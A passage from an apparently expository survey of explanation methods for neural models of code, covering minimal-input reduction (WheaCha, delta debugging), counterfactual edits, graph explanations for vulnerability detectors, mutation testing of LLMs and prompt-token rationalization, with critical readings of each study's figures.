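The study also listed the tokens that appeared in at least half of the reduced programs for a given method name. For the Code2Seq model, the tokens for `main` were `void`, `String` and `args`, which all appear in the standard declaration of a Java `main` method. Only `void` met the threshold for `init`, and no token did for `get`. Each minimal program explains a single prediction, and these explanations do not always reveal a general rule.

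A separate check suggests that variable names mattered when the lists did contain them. Renaming a variable to `var` in the original, full-length programs changed Code2Seq's prediction in 14% of cases. When the researchers renamed only variables on the lists that Perses had produced, the prediction changed in 38% of cases.

### Tokens that shift the score

So far the search has used only the label, even though the score changed a good deal in the `onCreate` example. Rabin, Hussain and colleagues recorded the score at every step in *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (2023). They call a token a distractor if removing it changes the score by at least 0.1 without changing the label.

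In one method, deleting the variable name `otherCast` and a dot raised Code2Seq's score for the right answer from 0.32 to 0.44. In another, deleting `throw` and `new` lowered it from 0.86 to 0.75. The definition covers both pairs of tokens, but only the first pair distracted the model in the everyday sense, since `throw` and `new` supported the prediction.

Across seven models and four tasks, the share of programs with at least one deletion that raised the score this much ranged from 28.5% (CodeBERT on code search) to 85% (a recurrent network on variable misuse). Part of the input therefore often counts against the model's own answer. A minimal program doesn't show this, because the search deletes those parts.

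These results support only limited conclusions about individual tokens. The most frequent distractors included `if`, `return`, `=` and `;`, which are among the most common tokens in any program, so the list may mostly reflect how often each token was deleted. Each deletion was also tested in a program that had already lost other code, and deleting the same token from the original program might have had no effect.

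### Separating wheat from chaff

A minimal input may be enough to produce a prediction without having influenced the model's prediction on the full program. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) illustrates this with a Java method that a model correctly named `addItem`. The method fetches a list called `mItems`, inserts an element with `mItems.add(position, genItem())` and then logs the message "Add item;". The logging statement alone is enough to make the model predict `addItem`, yet deleting it from the full method barely changed the probabilities of the top five names.

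They therefore require the part of the code that explains the prediction, which they call the wheat, to be necessary as well as sufficient, and to be the smallest part that is both. They call the rest of the code chaff.

On `greet`, plain minimisation returns whichever unsafe call it reaches first, while the wheat contains both calls. Having both is more useful to a programmer who wants to remove the warning, while the single call is more useful to someone who wants to know how little code is enough to trigger the detector.

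WheaCha searches in two stages. It first tests each statement alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, stopping at the first size where some group meets both conditions. It then trims the statements it found by deleting names or replacing them with a nonsense word that was not in the model's training data. Replacing a name can show that the model relied on the form of an expression and not on the name in it. In the `addItem` method, the first stage selected the insertion. The second stage removed both arguments, leaving `mItems.add()`, but could not delete or replace either remaining name.

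Testing every group of statements is practical only if the model relies on little of the code, because the number of groups grows quickly with their size. A 20-statement method has 1,350 groups of up to three statements but 21,699 of up to five. Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2018 to 2020 on over a million programs and report that three statements were always enough. The average search took less than 20 seconds.

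The wheat averaged 6 to 10 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. In roughly half to three quarters of cases it consisted only of isolated names, such as the single word `swapped` in a sorting method. Two of the models also received information about the program's data flow, but this mattered in fewer than 3% of cases. When Wang and colleagues removed the features that SIVAND had found, the prediction almost never changed.

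They also checked whether attribution scores pick out the same tokens. The top tenth of tokens by SHAP score contained all of the wheat in 4% to 6% of programs, and the top tenth by attention did so in 38% to 53%. Because WheaCha's own conditions define the wheat, these figures mainly show that SHAP measures something different.

### Neither the smallest nor the only one

Delta debugging works best if the test is monotone, meaning that if part of the input passes, every larger part containing it passes too. Tests based on a neural network's predictions are not guaranteed to be monotone. Suneja and colleagues found a detector with near-perfect scores that flagged an overflow under the condition `b < a` but stopped flagging it when they shortened the condition to `b`, although the overflow was still there.

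For example, when Wang and colleagues ran delta debugging on the `addItem` method with both of their conditions, the search reduced it to five pieces: `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`. It then tested each piece alone and each set of four, and all ten tests failed. The search stopped there because the result was 1-minimal, meaning that no single piece could be removed. But `mItems` and `add` together would have passed. The search would have had to remove three pieces at once to find that pair, and 1-minimality doesn't rule out such a reduction.

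Finding the true minimum requires testing every subset of a program's tokens, and a 76-token program has about 10²³ subsets. Wang and colleagues attempted an exhaustive check on 79,208 cases, chosen because their methods were short or they had little wheat. The check took almost three months and found nothing smaller than WheaCha had. On ordinary programs, delta debugging found the same wheat as WheaCha less than 9% of the time and otherwise stopped at something larger.

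One prediction can also have several minimal inputs. In 2022, Rabin and colleagues shrank the same Java method in three ways, each time keeping Code2Seq's prediction that its name was `main`. Deleting characters left a call to something named `Main`, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and pruning the syntax tree left the method's signature. Each reduced input was enough for the prediction, but a developer who sees only one might easily believe that the others played no part. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search with different units or a different order of deletion, and to show every result.

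### Code that no one would write

The main objection to this method is that code like `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` looks unlike anything in the model's training data. A network outputs something for any input, so its prediction for a strange fragment may be poor evidence of how it handles normal code. A fragment may keep the label by accident, and a harmless deletion may change the label only because the result looks odd.

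Suneja and colleagues respond by testing only code that compiles, because judging a model on random scraps would be unfair. This removes the worst cases, but the code shrinks less and can still be unnatural. Their minimal overflow example contains an endless loop with an empty body and a statement that is just a variable in brackets. Both compile, but hardly any programmer would write either. Filling the gaps with plausible code from a masked language model makes the result more natural.

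In the WheaCha study, Wang and colleagues generated reduced programs, had 458 students and 84 professional programmers confirm or reject a label for each, and retrained the models with these programs included so that code fragments would be familiar to them. If the original explanations had arisen because the fragments were unfamiliar, retraining should have changed them. WheaCha's explanations, the wheat, were identical before and after retraining in 92% to 97% of test programs, compared with only 38% to 46% for SIVAND's.

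This is good evidence for WheaCha and somewhat weaker evidence against SIVAND. The added programs imitated those WheaCha generates, so they familiarized the model with WheaCha's fragments more than with SIVAND's. Also, when a prediction has several minimal inputs, the search may find a different one after a slight change to the model, even if what the model relies on hasn't really changed.

Rabin and colleagues (2021) interpret these strange fragments differently. Their main finding is that a model keeps its answer, often with a high score, even after so much code is removed that the program no longer makes sense. They take this as evidence that the model makes little use of the function as a whole. This is reasonable for the fragment itself, since the model did give that answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the same clue when it read the full program. The second half of WheaCha's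 test gives better evidence about the full program, because removing a few tokens from a complete method leaves something much more like ordinary code.

### From programs to prompts

The code models in these experiments were small, and most were trained for a single task. Rabin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that training on many tasks might discourage such shortcuts. These experiments don't show whether today's large models are misled as easily, and recent work on those models has moved from shortening input programs to shortening prompts.

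In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied ddmin to a few-shot prompt, which contained worked examples of turning requests for Python functions into lists of logical constraints. They used six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, all well behind the best current ones. On average, they could delete 65% of the 1,749-character prompt and still get the same constraints for two test requests. The share ranged from 38% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B.

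Labels such as `P1` and `C1` and the text of the constraints were kept more often than average. The parts that explained how one example related to the next were the most dispensable, and 73% of them could be removed without harm. Larger models generally needed less of the prompt, but with only six models, the effect of size is hard to separate from their other differences. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model needed much less of the prompt than a Llama model of almost the same size.

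Because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, Alfageeh and colleagues accepted a deletion only if the output matched on both requests and then matched again on a second run. If the second run gave a different result, they treated the deletion as unresolved and kept the text. A shortened prompt that works 70% of the time will still pass both runs 49% of the time, and a search that tries many candidates is more likely to accept an unreliable one. In ten fresh runs at temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced the original constraints every time with their shortened prompts. One of the other two, Qwen-2.5-72b, left out a constraint from each half of the second request.

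Whether a shortened prompt is sufficient also depends on the model. When Alfageeh and colleagues gave each shortened prompt to the other five models at temperature 0, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78%. The prompt shortened to about 63 tokens for Qwen-2.5-32b worked for none of the others. A team that trims a prompt for one model should expect to retest it when switching to another. These results all come from a single prompt and two requests, so they are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to what can be removed from prompts in general.

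*SkillReducer* (2026) uses ddmin to shorten the descriptions that tell an agent when to use a particular skill, or packaged set of instructions. It removes clauses and tests whether the agent still picks the right skill. It assumes the test is monotone, which is risky given the `addItem` example, because a clause that looks necessary may be needed only when other removable clauses are present.

Prompts also lack the grammar that made Perses efficient. *AutoDiDact* (2026), a reducer for ordinary software inputs, infers the units and their nesting by running tests on the failing input. This could suit prompts that mix prose, code and logs, provided the model answers consistently enough for the test results to be reliable.

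## Editing code to reverse the prediction

A minimal input shows which code is enough to trigger a warning, but a developer usually wants to know what to change to make the warning go away. A counterfactual explanation shows this more directly. It is a small, realistic edit that would have changed the model's prediction.

Cito, Dillig, Murali and Chandra developed a way to find such edits in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021). They worked with three models at Facebook that resembled CodeBERT in design and read diffs, the lists of lines that a proposed change adds and removes. One model predicted whether a change would slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether it might let untrusted data spread through the program. One of their examples begins like this, slightly simplified:

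```diff
- $handle = await Store::genStoreHandle($vc);
+ $handle = await Store::genHandle($vc);
```

The old call was optimised for this kind of data, and the new one is general-purpose. The diff adds several other lines that could also slow the program down. Suppose the model predicts a slowdown. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would not have predicted one if the new call had been `genSimple` instead of `genHandle`. The developer now knows to look at that call first. `genSimple` isn't necessarily the right fix, because it may not do what the program needs.

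### How an explanation differs from an attack

Let M(P) be the model's prediction for a program P, G(P) the correct answer, and P′ the edited program. Cito and colleagues set three conditions for a counterfactual explanation:

1. The prediction changes: M(P) ≠ M(P′).
2. The correct answer changes: G(P) ≠ G(P′).
3. The edited program is natural, meaning that it resembles the programs in the model's training data.

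An adversarial example, a small edit designed to fool a model, meets the first condition but not the second. If renaming a variable makes a detector miss a buffer overflow, the prediction has changed but the overflow is still there. Adversarial examples don't have to look natural either.

The third condition rules out edits such as making the example function return `await 5`. No programmer would wait for the number 5, so the prediction might change just because the code is strange, as can happen after a deletion.

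A search can check the first condition by running the model, and it can favour natural edits by generating plausible code. It can't check the second condition. Nobody knows for certain whether a change slows the software down until the company deploys it and measures the result, which is impractical for the thousands of edits a search may try. If a tool could work out the correct answers by itself, the model would be unnecessary.

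Cito and colleagues therefore assume that the model is accurate on natural code. M(P) and G(P) then nearly always agree, so an edit that changes the prediction probably changes the correct answer too. But one of their examples explains a warning about untrusted data by changing the variable name `content`. If the edit only renames the variable throughout the diff, the data still flows to the same places and the correct answer doesn't change. Learning that the model relied on a name is useful, but under their definition this edit is closer to an adversarial example than to an explanation.

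### Searching for the edit

The search uses two models: the one whose prediction needs explaining, and a masked language model that suggests replacement code. It works as follows:

1. Mask one token in the diff.
2. Let the masked language model propose replacements that suit the surrounding code.
3. Insert each replacement and run the first model on the result. If the prediction changes, record the edit as an explanation.
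4. After trying every token, take the most promising set that has not changed the prediction, add each remaining token to it in turn, and repeat steps 1 to 3 with the enlarged sets. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In the `genHandle` example, one replacement is enough. Other predictions depend on two places at once, for instance if a later call to `store` relies on the optimisation in `genStoreHandle`. Suppose the slowdown score starts at 0.92 and the model gives a warning above 0.5. With invented scores, part of the search might look like this:

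| Round | Tokens replaced | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `$content` | 0.90 | No change in the prediction |
| 1 | `store` | 0.71 | No change in the prediction |
| 1 | `genHandle` | 0.64 | No change, but the most promising |
| 2 | `genHandle` and `$content` | 0.63 | No change in the prediction |
| 2 | `genHandle` and `store` | 0.31 | The warning disappears, so record the edit |

Enlarging only the best set saves a lot of time. For a diff of 300 tokens with five replacements per set, the first round takes 1,500 runs and the second about as many. Testing all 44,850 pairs would take more than 224,000 runs. However, the search can miss a small explanation when causes are redundant, as with the two unsafe calls in `greet`.

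Discussions with three engineers led Cito and colleagues to add two requirements. The first is consistency, which means that an edit that replaces an identifier must replace it everywhere in the diff. Renaming a class where the program imports it but not where the program uses it produces code that makes no sense. The second is proximity, so the search prioritizes edits that are close together. The engineers found explanations confusing when they combined a change near the top of a diff with one near the bottom. These requirements can conflict, because replacing a common name everywhere may alter many distant lines.

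The researchers also considered allowing edits only in the lines the developer had added, since those are the easiest to act on. They decided against it because the models also used the deleted and unchanged lines.

The search took about 30 seconds for small diffs and up to 10 minutes for very large ones. This is too slow for a developer who wants to try several ideas, so Cito and colleagues ran it in advance and attached the results to the code review.

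A large language model can also propose an edit to explain its own prediction, which makes the search much shorter. Someone still has to test the edit, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which studied text classification, found such explanations unreliable. The test has to be in a new conversation, because the model's first answer could otherwise influence its second. The proposed edit also may not be the smallest one that reverses the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how much of the original text an edit keeps, but does not treat a high score as proof that no smaller edit would work.

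### Replacing tokens or removing them

Cito and colleagues compared their search with SEDC, an older method that removes tokens until the prediction changes. They used the model for untrusted data because specialists had already recorded their reasons for judging some of those diffs. They chose 30 diffs at random and kept the 11 for which their own search had found an explanation of at most five tokens.

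Two authors then identified the tokens each specialist's reason referred to. They counted an explanation as a match if at least half of the tokens overlapped, and considered up to five explanations per diff. If only one method produced a match, that method won the case. If both did, the one with the shorter explanation won.

Replacement won nine of the 11 cases, removal won one, and they tied in one. Removal found no explanation in four cases. In each of the other seven, the two methods' explanations differed in average length by less than one token, so removal may have lost some cases narrowly on length rather than by failing to match.

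The choice of cases favoured replacement, because Cito and colleagues left out the 19 diffs on which their replacement search had failed, and removal might have succeeded on some of those. Those failures also mean that replacement gave no usable explanation for nearly two thirds of the original sample. Cito and colleagues judged the matches themselves, and turning a reason written in ordinary language into a list of tokens could introduce bias. The search returned as many as 124 explanations for one diff, and only one of the top five had to match. Even a fair match would show only that an explanation is plausible to a specialist, which does not establish that it is faithful to the model.

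### When the edit makes no sense

A nonsensical explanation can still help a reviewer spot a wrong prediction. Suppose the only edit that removes a slowdown warning replaces `genUIElementToRender`, a call that displays a dialog. A reviewer who sees that this call doesn't affect the program's speed knows that the edit shouldn't change the correct answer. Cito and colleagues would conclude that the warning was false. They report a strong correlation between nonsensical explanations and wrong predictions but don't quantify it.

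With two possible labels, an edit that changes the prediction but not the correct answer shows only that the model is wrong about exactly one of the two programs, which may be the edited one. The search makes it more likely to be the edited one, because it tries many edits and reports only those that change the prediction. Suppose a warning is correct, and the search tries 1,500 edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. If the model is wrong about 1% of the edited programs, and its errors are independent, the search will find about 15 nonsensical explanations. Real errors tend to cluster, so the number could be zero or much higher. A single nonsensical edit among several sensible ones is therefore weak evidence that the warning is false, but it is stronger evidence if the search finds nothing else.

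The inference also fails when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 564 pairs of functions from the PrimeVul dataset, each consisting of the code before and after a real security fix. If the fix works, the correct answer changes from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable", so a good detector should give the vulnerable version the higher score. CodeBERT and three similar models more often gave the higher score to the fixed version.

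The main reason was length. In the training data, 0.27% of functions in the shortest group were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest, and most fixes add code. In one example, a fix to a program that reads ZIP files raised CodeBERT's score above the warning threshold. Adding wordless comments with the same number of tokens as the fix also raised the score above the threshold.

Bian and colleagues tested this on 133 pairs in which the fix had made the function longer. The four models initially gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 12% to 28% of pairs. After the researchers added unrelated comments to make the vulnerable version longer than the fixed one, this rose to 59% to 91%.

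Deleting a few harmless lines might be enough to make a detector like this drop its warning. A developer would be right to call that edit nonsensical but could be wrong to dismiss the warning, because the edit shows only that the model's prediction had a bad basis, and the function may still be vulnerable. Cito and colleagues' search would probably miss this problem, because replacing tokens one for one hardly changes the function's length.

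### Cutting links in a program graph

Some vulnerability detectors take a graph of the program as input instead of its text. In a program dependence graph, each node is a statement, and an edge shows that one statement depends on another, either for a value it uses or for whether it runs. A graph neural network classifies the program by passing information along these edges. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CFExplainer, which looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable".

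A real flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, illustrates the idea. FFmpeg read the size of a chunk of data from a web server without checking whether it was negative. It then used the smaller of that size and another length to decide how much to write into a buffer. A method that looks for a sufficient part of the graph might highlight the lines that write to the buffer. In the illustration, cutting the single edge between reading the size and calculating the smaller value changes the model's verdict. This leads the developer back to the unchecked size, where the problem began.

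Trying every combination of edges would take too long, so CFExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually to reduce this quantity:

L = α · P(vulnerable) + (1 − α) · D

P(vulnerable) is the detector's output for the weighted graph, and D measures how far the weights are from the original graph, where every edge has a weight of 1. α determines which of the two matters more. Suppose a small change to the weights gives P = 0.40 and D = 0.2, and a larger one gives P = 0.10 and D = 1.5. If α is 0.9, L is 0.38 for the small change and 0.24 for the larger one, so the larger one is better. If α is 0.5, L is 0.30 for the small change and 0.80 for the larger one, so the small change is better.

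After 800 rounds of adjustment, CFExplainer removes the edges with the lowest weights, eight by default. It can then test all 255 combinations of those eight to offer several explanations. Adjusting the weights requires calculations through the detector itself, so someone who can see only the detector's labels can't use the method.

Chu and colleagues compared the explanations with real fixes in Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions. They counted an explanation as correct if it included a line that the fix had deleted or modified. CFExplainer was correct for 54% to 61% of functions, depending on the detector. This was well above the average of six other methods, but the best of them came within about five percentage points on every detector and tied with CFExplainer on one. The fixes had changed only about 14% of the lines in CFExplainer's explanations, so a developer would still have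 to read a lot of other code.

Removing the edges that CFExplainer selected also changed the prediction more often than removing those selected by the other methods. This is expected, since CFExplainer selects edges to change the prediction.

The four detectors were only 71% to 72% accurate, and Chu and colleagues explained only vulnerable functions that the detectors had correctly flagged, so the results don't cover explanations of false alarms. Chu and colleagues also warn that a detector with biased patterns may misjudge the edited graph, making the explanation misleading.

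CFExplainer also edits a graph of the program rather than the program itself. After it cuts the edge in the FFmpeg example, the statement that calculates the smaller value still uses the size that FFmpeg read from the server. No source code would produce that graph, so it is unclear what its correct label would be or whether it counts as natural. To test the explanation on real code, a developer would have to turn it into a code edit, such as adding a check for negative sizes, and run the detector again.

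### Edits with a known right answer

Another approach is to choose an edit first and then check whether the model responds correctly. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) calls its version counterfactual analysis for programming concept predicates. A predicate here is a statement about a program, such as "these two lines can run in either order".

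Researchers tested models on completing Python functions. Starting from a correct solution, they made an edit that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged and ran the tests to confirm this. They then cut off the original and edited solutions at the same point, had the model complete both, and ran the tests on the results. A model that properly handles the concept involved in the edit should do equally well on both versions.

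An edit should change as few other properties of the program as possible, so that a failure points to a particular concept. Hooda and colleagues note that no edit to a program can change exactly one. One of their edits reverses the condition of an `if` statement, which means that the two branches have to change places. StarCoder, an open model from 2023, had correctly completed a function that finds the largest sum along a path through a triangle of numbers. The original condition used `>`. With the reversed condition, it produced this:

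```python
if tri[i+1][j] <= tri[i+1][j+1]:
    tri[i][j] += tri[i+1][j]
else:
    tri[i][j] += tri[i+1][j+1]
```

The model had written the same two branches as before, so the function now adds the smaller number each time.

To measure the effect of an edit, let A(x) be 1 if the completion of program x passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The mutation effect is |A(x′) − A(x)|, where x′ is the edited program. It is 1 if the edit changes the result and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many programs is the average mutation effect, shown here for StarCoder:

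| Edit | Basic problems | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an `if` condition | 21.1% | 30.9% |
| Swap two independent statements | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Rename a variable from its second assignment onwards | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| Give variables random names | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Shuffle the names among the variables | 19.4% | 21.2% |

The 5.0% in the third row comes from a set of only 22 pairs, so it could easily be due to chance. Across the ten models, the effect reached 34%. Larger models generally did better, and swapping independent statements did the least harm. The models, such as Llama 2 and PaLM 2, are now far behind the best, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

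The results for the reversed conditions suggest that StarCoder relied partly on patterns common in its training data, where `>` appeared 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the share of correct completions by 16.9 percentage points, but the opposite replacement lowered it by only 1.5.

The average mutation effect can make a model look less reliable than its pass rates do, because it counts improvements as well as failures, and Hooda and colleagues leave out problems where the model fails on both versions. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a model passes both versions of 50, only the original version of 5, only the edited version of another 5, and neither version of 40. It passes 55 problems with or without the edit, but the average mutation effect is 10/60, or 17%. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the code looked odd. The random five-letter names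 are unusual in ordinary Python, though Hooda and colleagues justify them by pointing out that compressed or deliberately obscured programs contain such names.

Cito and colleagues' method looks for any edit that would reverse a given warning, so it is more useful for explaining that warning. Hooda and colleagues' method is better suited to choosing between models, because it applies the same edit to many programs. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) also uses behaviour-preserving edits to test tools that revise code in response to review comments.

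### What replaces a flipped label

When a model writes code or text, almost any edit to its input will change some of the output, so the experimenter needs a way to decide which changes matter. *CELL your Model* (2024), which deals with general text, searches for the prompt closest to the original whose response is different enough according to a scoring function. It measures closeness by the number of times it masked and refilled words. For code, experimenters often run tests instead of using a scoring function.

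In *Success is in the Details*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made small edits to the descriptions of 186 programming problems so that each required a different solution. In one case, changing "add one" to "double one" changed the whole algorithm. Experienced competitive programmers solved the edited problems, and the researchers ran their solutions on the original test inputs to get new expected outputs. Code that doesn't account for the edit will usually fail the new tests.

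Most of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did worse on the edited problems, often by more than 15%. Reasoning models lost less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The most common mistake was to solve the original problem, which Luo and colleagues think may have happened because that problem or something similar was in the models' training data. But some models identified the edit and still failed because the new problem was unusual, so the lower scores don't only reflect failures to detect the edit.

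If the output is a description of the code, a person can judge whether it reflects the edit. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) edited programs to change their behaviour and compared a model's summaries from before and after. When they changed a function to return the last element of a heap (`heap[-1]`) instead of the smallest (`heap[0]`), GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. Across 150 edits to short Python programs, one of the researchers could identify the change from GPT-4's summaries 49.3% of the time and from GPT-5.2's 85.3% of the time.

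A summary can fail this test without being false. When Khatib and colleagues removed a return value from another function, neither of GPT-4's summaries mentioned what the function returned. The second summary was too vague to reveal the change, but it did not describe the old behaviour.

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, gave edited programs to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and asked for tests that would pass. One program reads n strings and counts the distinct ones. The researchers changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so the program skips the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected answer of 10, but the edited program prints 9.

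The average pass rate was 100% for the original programs, 66.5% after edits that changed behaviour and 78.9% after edits that didn't. The 100% figure is artificially high because Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which every test had passed. They had to test Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,155 Python programs to find 100 of these. A second attempt at the unchanged programs would probably have scored below 100% too, so the edits may not account for the whole drop.

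The failed tests are better evidence. Of the 23,977 tests that failed after a change in behaviour, 99% ran the edited code and passed on the original program, so the models had evidently written tests for the old behaviour.

It is harder to say whether this was a mistake. It was under the instructions, which asked for tests that pass on the code as given. But the models had no description of what the program was meant to do, and `range(n - 1)` looks like a common programming error. A developer who had typed `n - 1` by accident would want the test to fail. In Khatib and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 described the edited code as faulty in more than 48% of the cases where its summary revealed the change.

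## Scoring the parts of a prompt behind generated code

A vulnerability detector makes one prediction per function, but a model that writes a function makes one for every token, and each token can depend on different parts of the prompt. The model also adds each token it writes to its own input. Suppose it has just completed this function from the comment and the header:

```python
# Return the scores from highest to lowest.
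def rank(scores):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)
```

A developer wants to know why the code sorts in descending order. One way to find out is to delete the comment and recalculate the probability of each token, leaving the earlier output as it was. The numbers here are invented:

| Token | Probability with the comment | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| The comma after `scores` | 0.90 | 0.10 |
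| `reverse` | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| `True` | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The comment appears to have almost no direct effect on `True`, because `reverse=` is already in the context and makes `True` likely on its own. But without the comment, the model would probably have closed the bracket after `scores` and never written `reverse=`, so the comment has a large indirect effect on `True` through the earlier output.

Scoring the tokens together solves part of this problem. The probability of all three falls from 0.85 to 0.06 without the comment, mostly because of the comma. The experimenter can also have the model write the function again without the comment. This includes the indirect effects but requires comparing two different programs.

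Scoring every input token for every output token also produces too many scores for a developer to read. In the newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, eight input tokens and six output tokens produce 48 scores, calculated for one output token at a time with the earlier output appended to the input. A 500-token prompt and a 100-token function would produce 50,000, not counting the influence of earlier output tokens on later ones. The methods below therefore group the tokens or score the output as a whole.

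### Building up from an empty context

Unlike delta debugging, which starts with the whole input and deletes code, greedy rationalization starts with nothing and adds tokens until the model makes its original prediction. The added tokens are the rationale. Researchers first used the algorithm on ordinary text, and *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* applies it to code in a framework called CodeQ.

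Let wₜ be the token to explain and r⁽ᵏ⁾ the set of context tokens chosen after k rounds, with r⁽⁰⁾ empty. Each round adds one token:

r⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {j*}, where j* is the j that maximizes P(wₜ | r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {j})

In practice, this means:

1. Add each unused context token to the current set in turn, and record the probability of the target each time.
2. Keep the token that gave the highest probability.
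3. Stop if the target is now the model's most probable next token. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Take the earlier example, in which the model completes `return width *` with `height`. Ignoring whitespace, the context has 11 tokens. With invented probabilities, the search might go like this:

| Round | Tokens in the context | P(`height`) | Most probable next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.0001 | `import` |
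| 1 | `height` | 0.20 | `)` |
| 2 | `height`, `*` | 0.45 | `height` |

The rationale consists of the parameter `height` and the multiplication sign, which the search finds in 11 + 10 = 21 runs. The search stops as soon as `height` is the most likely prediction, even if its probability is below the 0.95 that the full context might give it.

The algorithm never removes a token it has added. If one token looks best in the first round but two others would have been enough without it, the first token stays in the rationale. The rationale is sufficient, but it may not be the smallest possible, or even 1-minimal.

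CodeQ's developers chose greedy rationalization partly to save computation. They estimate that a common version of SHAP needs about 3,048 model runs to explain one prediction from a 500-token prompt. Greedy rationalization needs roughly the number of tokens in the prompt multiplied by the number in the rationale. In one of their examples, the rationale for the word `else` had seven tokens, including `if`, `self` and a line break. Finding seven tokens in a 500-token prompt would take 3,479 runs, so greedy rationalization needs fewer runs than SHAP only if the rationale or the prompt is short.

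### Fine-tuning on partial inputs

A context such as `height *` is as unnatural as the fragments that delta debugging leaves, so the first rounds of the search are unreliable. CodeQ addresses this by fine-tuning the model on inputs with randomly chosen tokens removed. Fine-tuning codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter Python completion model, took 60,000 steps with a dropout rate of 0.5.

The rationale then describes the fine-tuned model, so a developer who uses the original model has to assume that both rely on the same tokens. This assumption is easier to defend for codeparrot-small than for many models, because CodeQ's developers fine-tuned it on its original training data at a low learning rate. But matching outputs wouldn't be enough to confirm the assumption, because two models can produce the same output from different clues, as they did in the `mtime` example.

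Fine-tuning can certainly change attributions. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, studied models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. They removed one word at a time from a regulation and measured the change in the log-probability of the whole target script:

score of word i = log P(script | full rule) − log P(script | rule without word i)

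They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways and compared the resulting word scores on 79 regulations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores from LoRA, which trains only a small set of parameters, and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the model at lower precision, had an average similarity of 0.45. Both had a similarity of only 0.29 to the scores from full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter.

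All three versions learned the same task from the same data, yet they gave weight to quite different words. Shi and colleagues don't compare two runs of the same method, so some of the difference could be variation between training runs. Either way, an explanation from one version does not reliably apply to another. CodeQ's fine-tuning is gentler, because it doesn't teach the model a new task, but anyone relying on the rationales should check them on the original model. A simple test would be to remove the rationale from the full prompt and measure the drop in the target's probability.

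### From tokens to programming concepts

A rationale such as `if`, `self` and a line break explains the model's prediction of one token. CodeQ combines thousands of rationales into a description of the model's general behaviour. It records each rationale in a table that shows which context tokens supported which output tokens. It then uses the syntax tree to replace each token with a category, so `if` becomes "conditionals", and words in comments and docstrings are labelled as nouns, verbs and so on. Averaging the tables over many programs shows how strongly, say, punctuation supports the prediction of loops.

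The developers tested codeparrot-small on four sets of 100 Python prompts. They ran each prompt 30 times, which gave 12,000 generated sequences. They also measured the entropy of the rationales, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is high when the rationales are spread evenly over many possibilities:

| Prompt contents | Entropy by token (bits) | Entropy by category (bits) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and part of the body | 18.18 | 9.74 | 46.4% |
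| Docstring, signature and body | 20.83 | 9.95 | 52.2% |
| Docstring and signature | 20.89 | 9.98 | 52.2% |
| Docstring only | 19.82 | 9.93 | 49.9% |

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* reports this as a fall of over 50%, but entropy fell that much in only two of the four sets. The paper treats the fall as evidence that the categories capture real structure in the model's reasoning. But merging outcomes never raises entropy, whether or not the groups make sense. For example, eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3 bits, and dividing them at random into two groups of four reduces it to 1 bit, a fall of 67%. A useful test would compare CodeQ's categories with random groups of the same sizes.

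The entropy figures are also hard to interpret. The results list 30 categories, and a distribution over 30 outcomes can have at most 4.9 bits of entropy. The 9.7 to 10 bits in the table must therefore be the entropy of something more detailed, perhaps pairs of categories.

The main finding is that the model relied much more on shallow cues, such as indentation and punctuation, than on the logic of the program. On prompts with a signature and part of the body, punctuation appeared in rationales about 36,600 times per run, compared with 328 for conditionals and 261 for loops. However, ordinary code contains far more brackets and commas than loops, so punctuation would appear in more rationales even if the model were equally likely to use every token. A fair comparison would divide each count by the number of times that category appeared in the context.

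Tokens from the more meaningful categories appeared in rationales less often, but were associated with higher probabilities when they did. The median probability was 0.058 for punctuation, 0.070 for conditionals, 0.092 for loops and 0.187 for exceptions. The most frequent category was "errors", with about 180,000 appearances. This is probably the parser's label for code it couldn't analyse, which is common when a function stops halfway.

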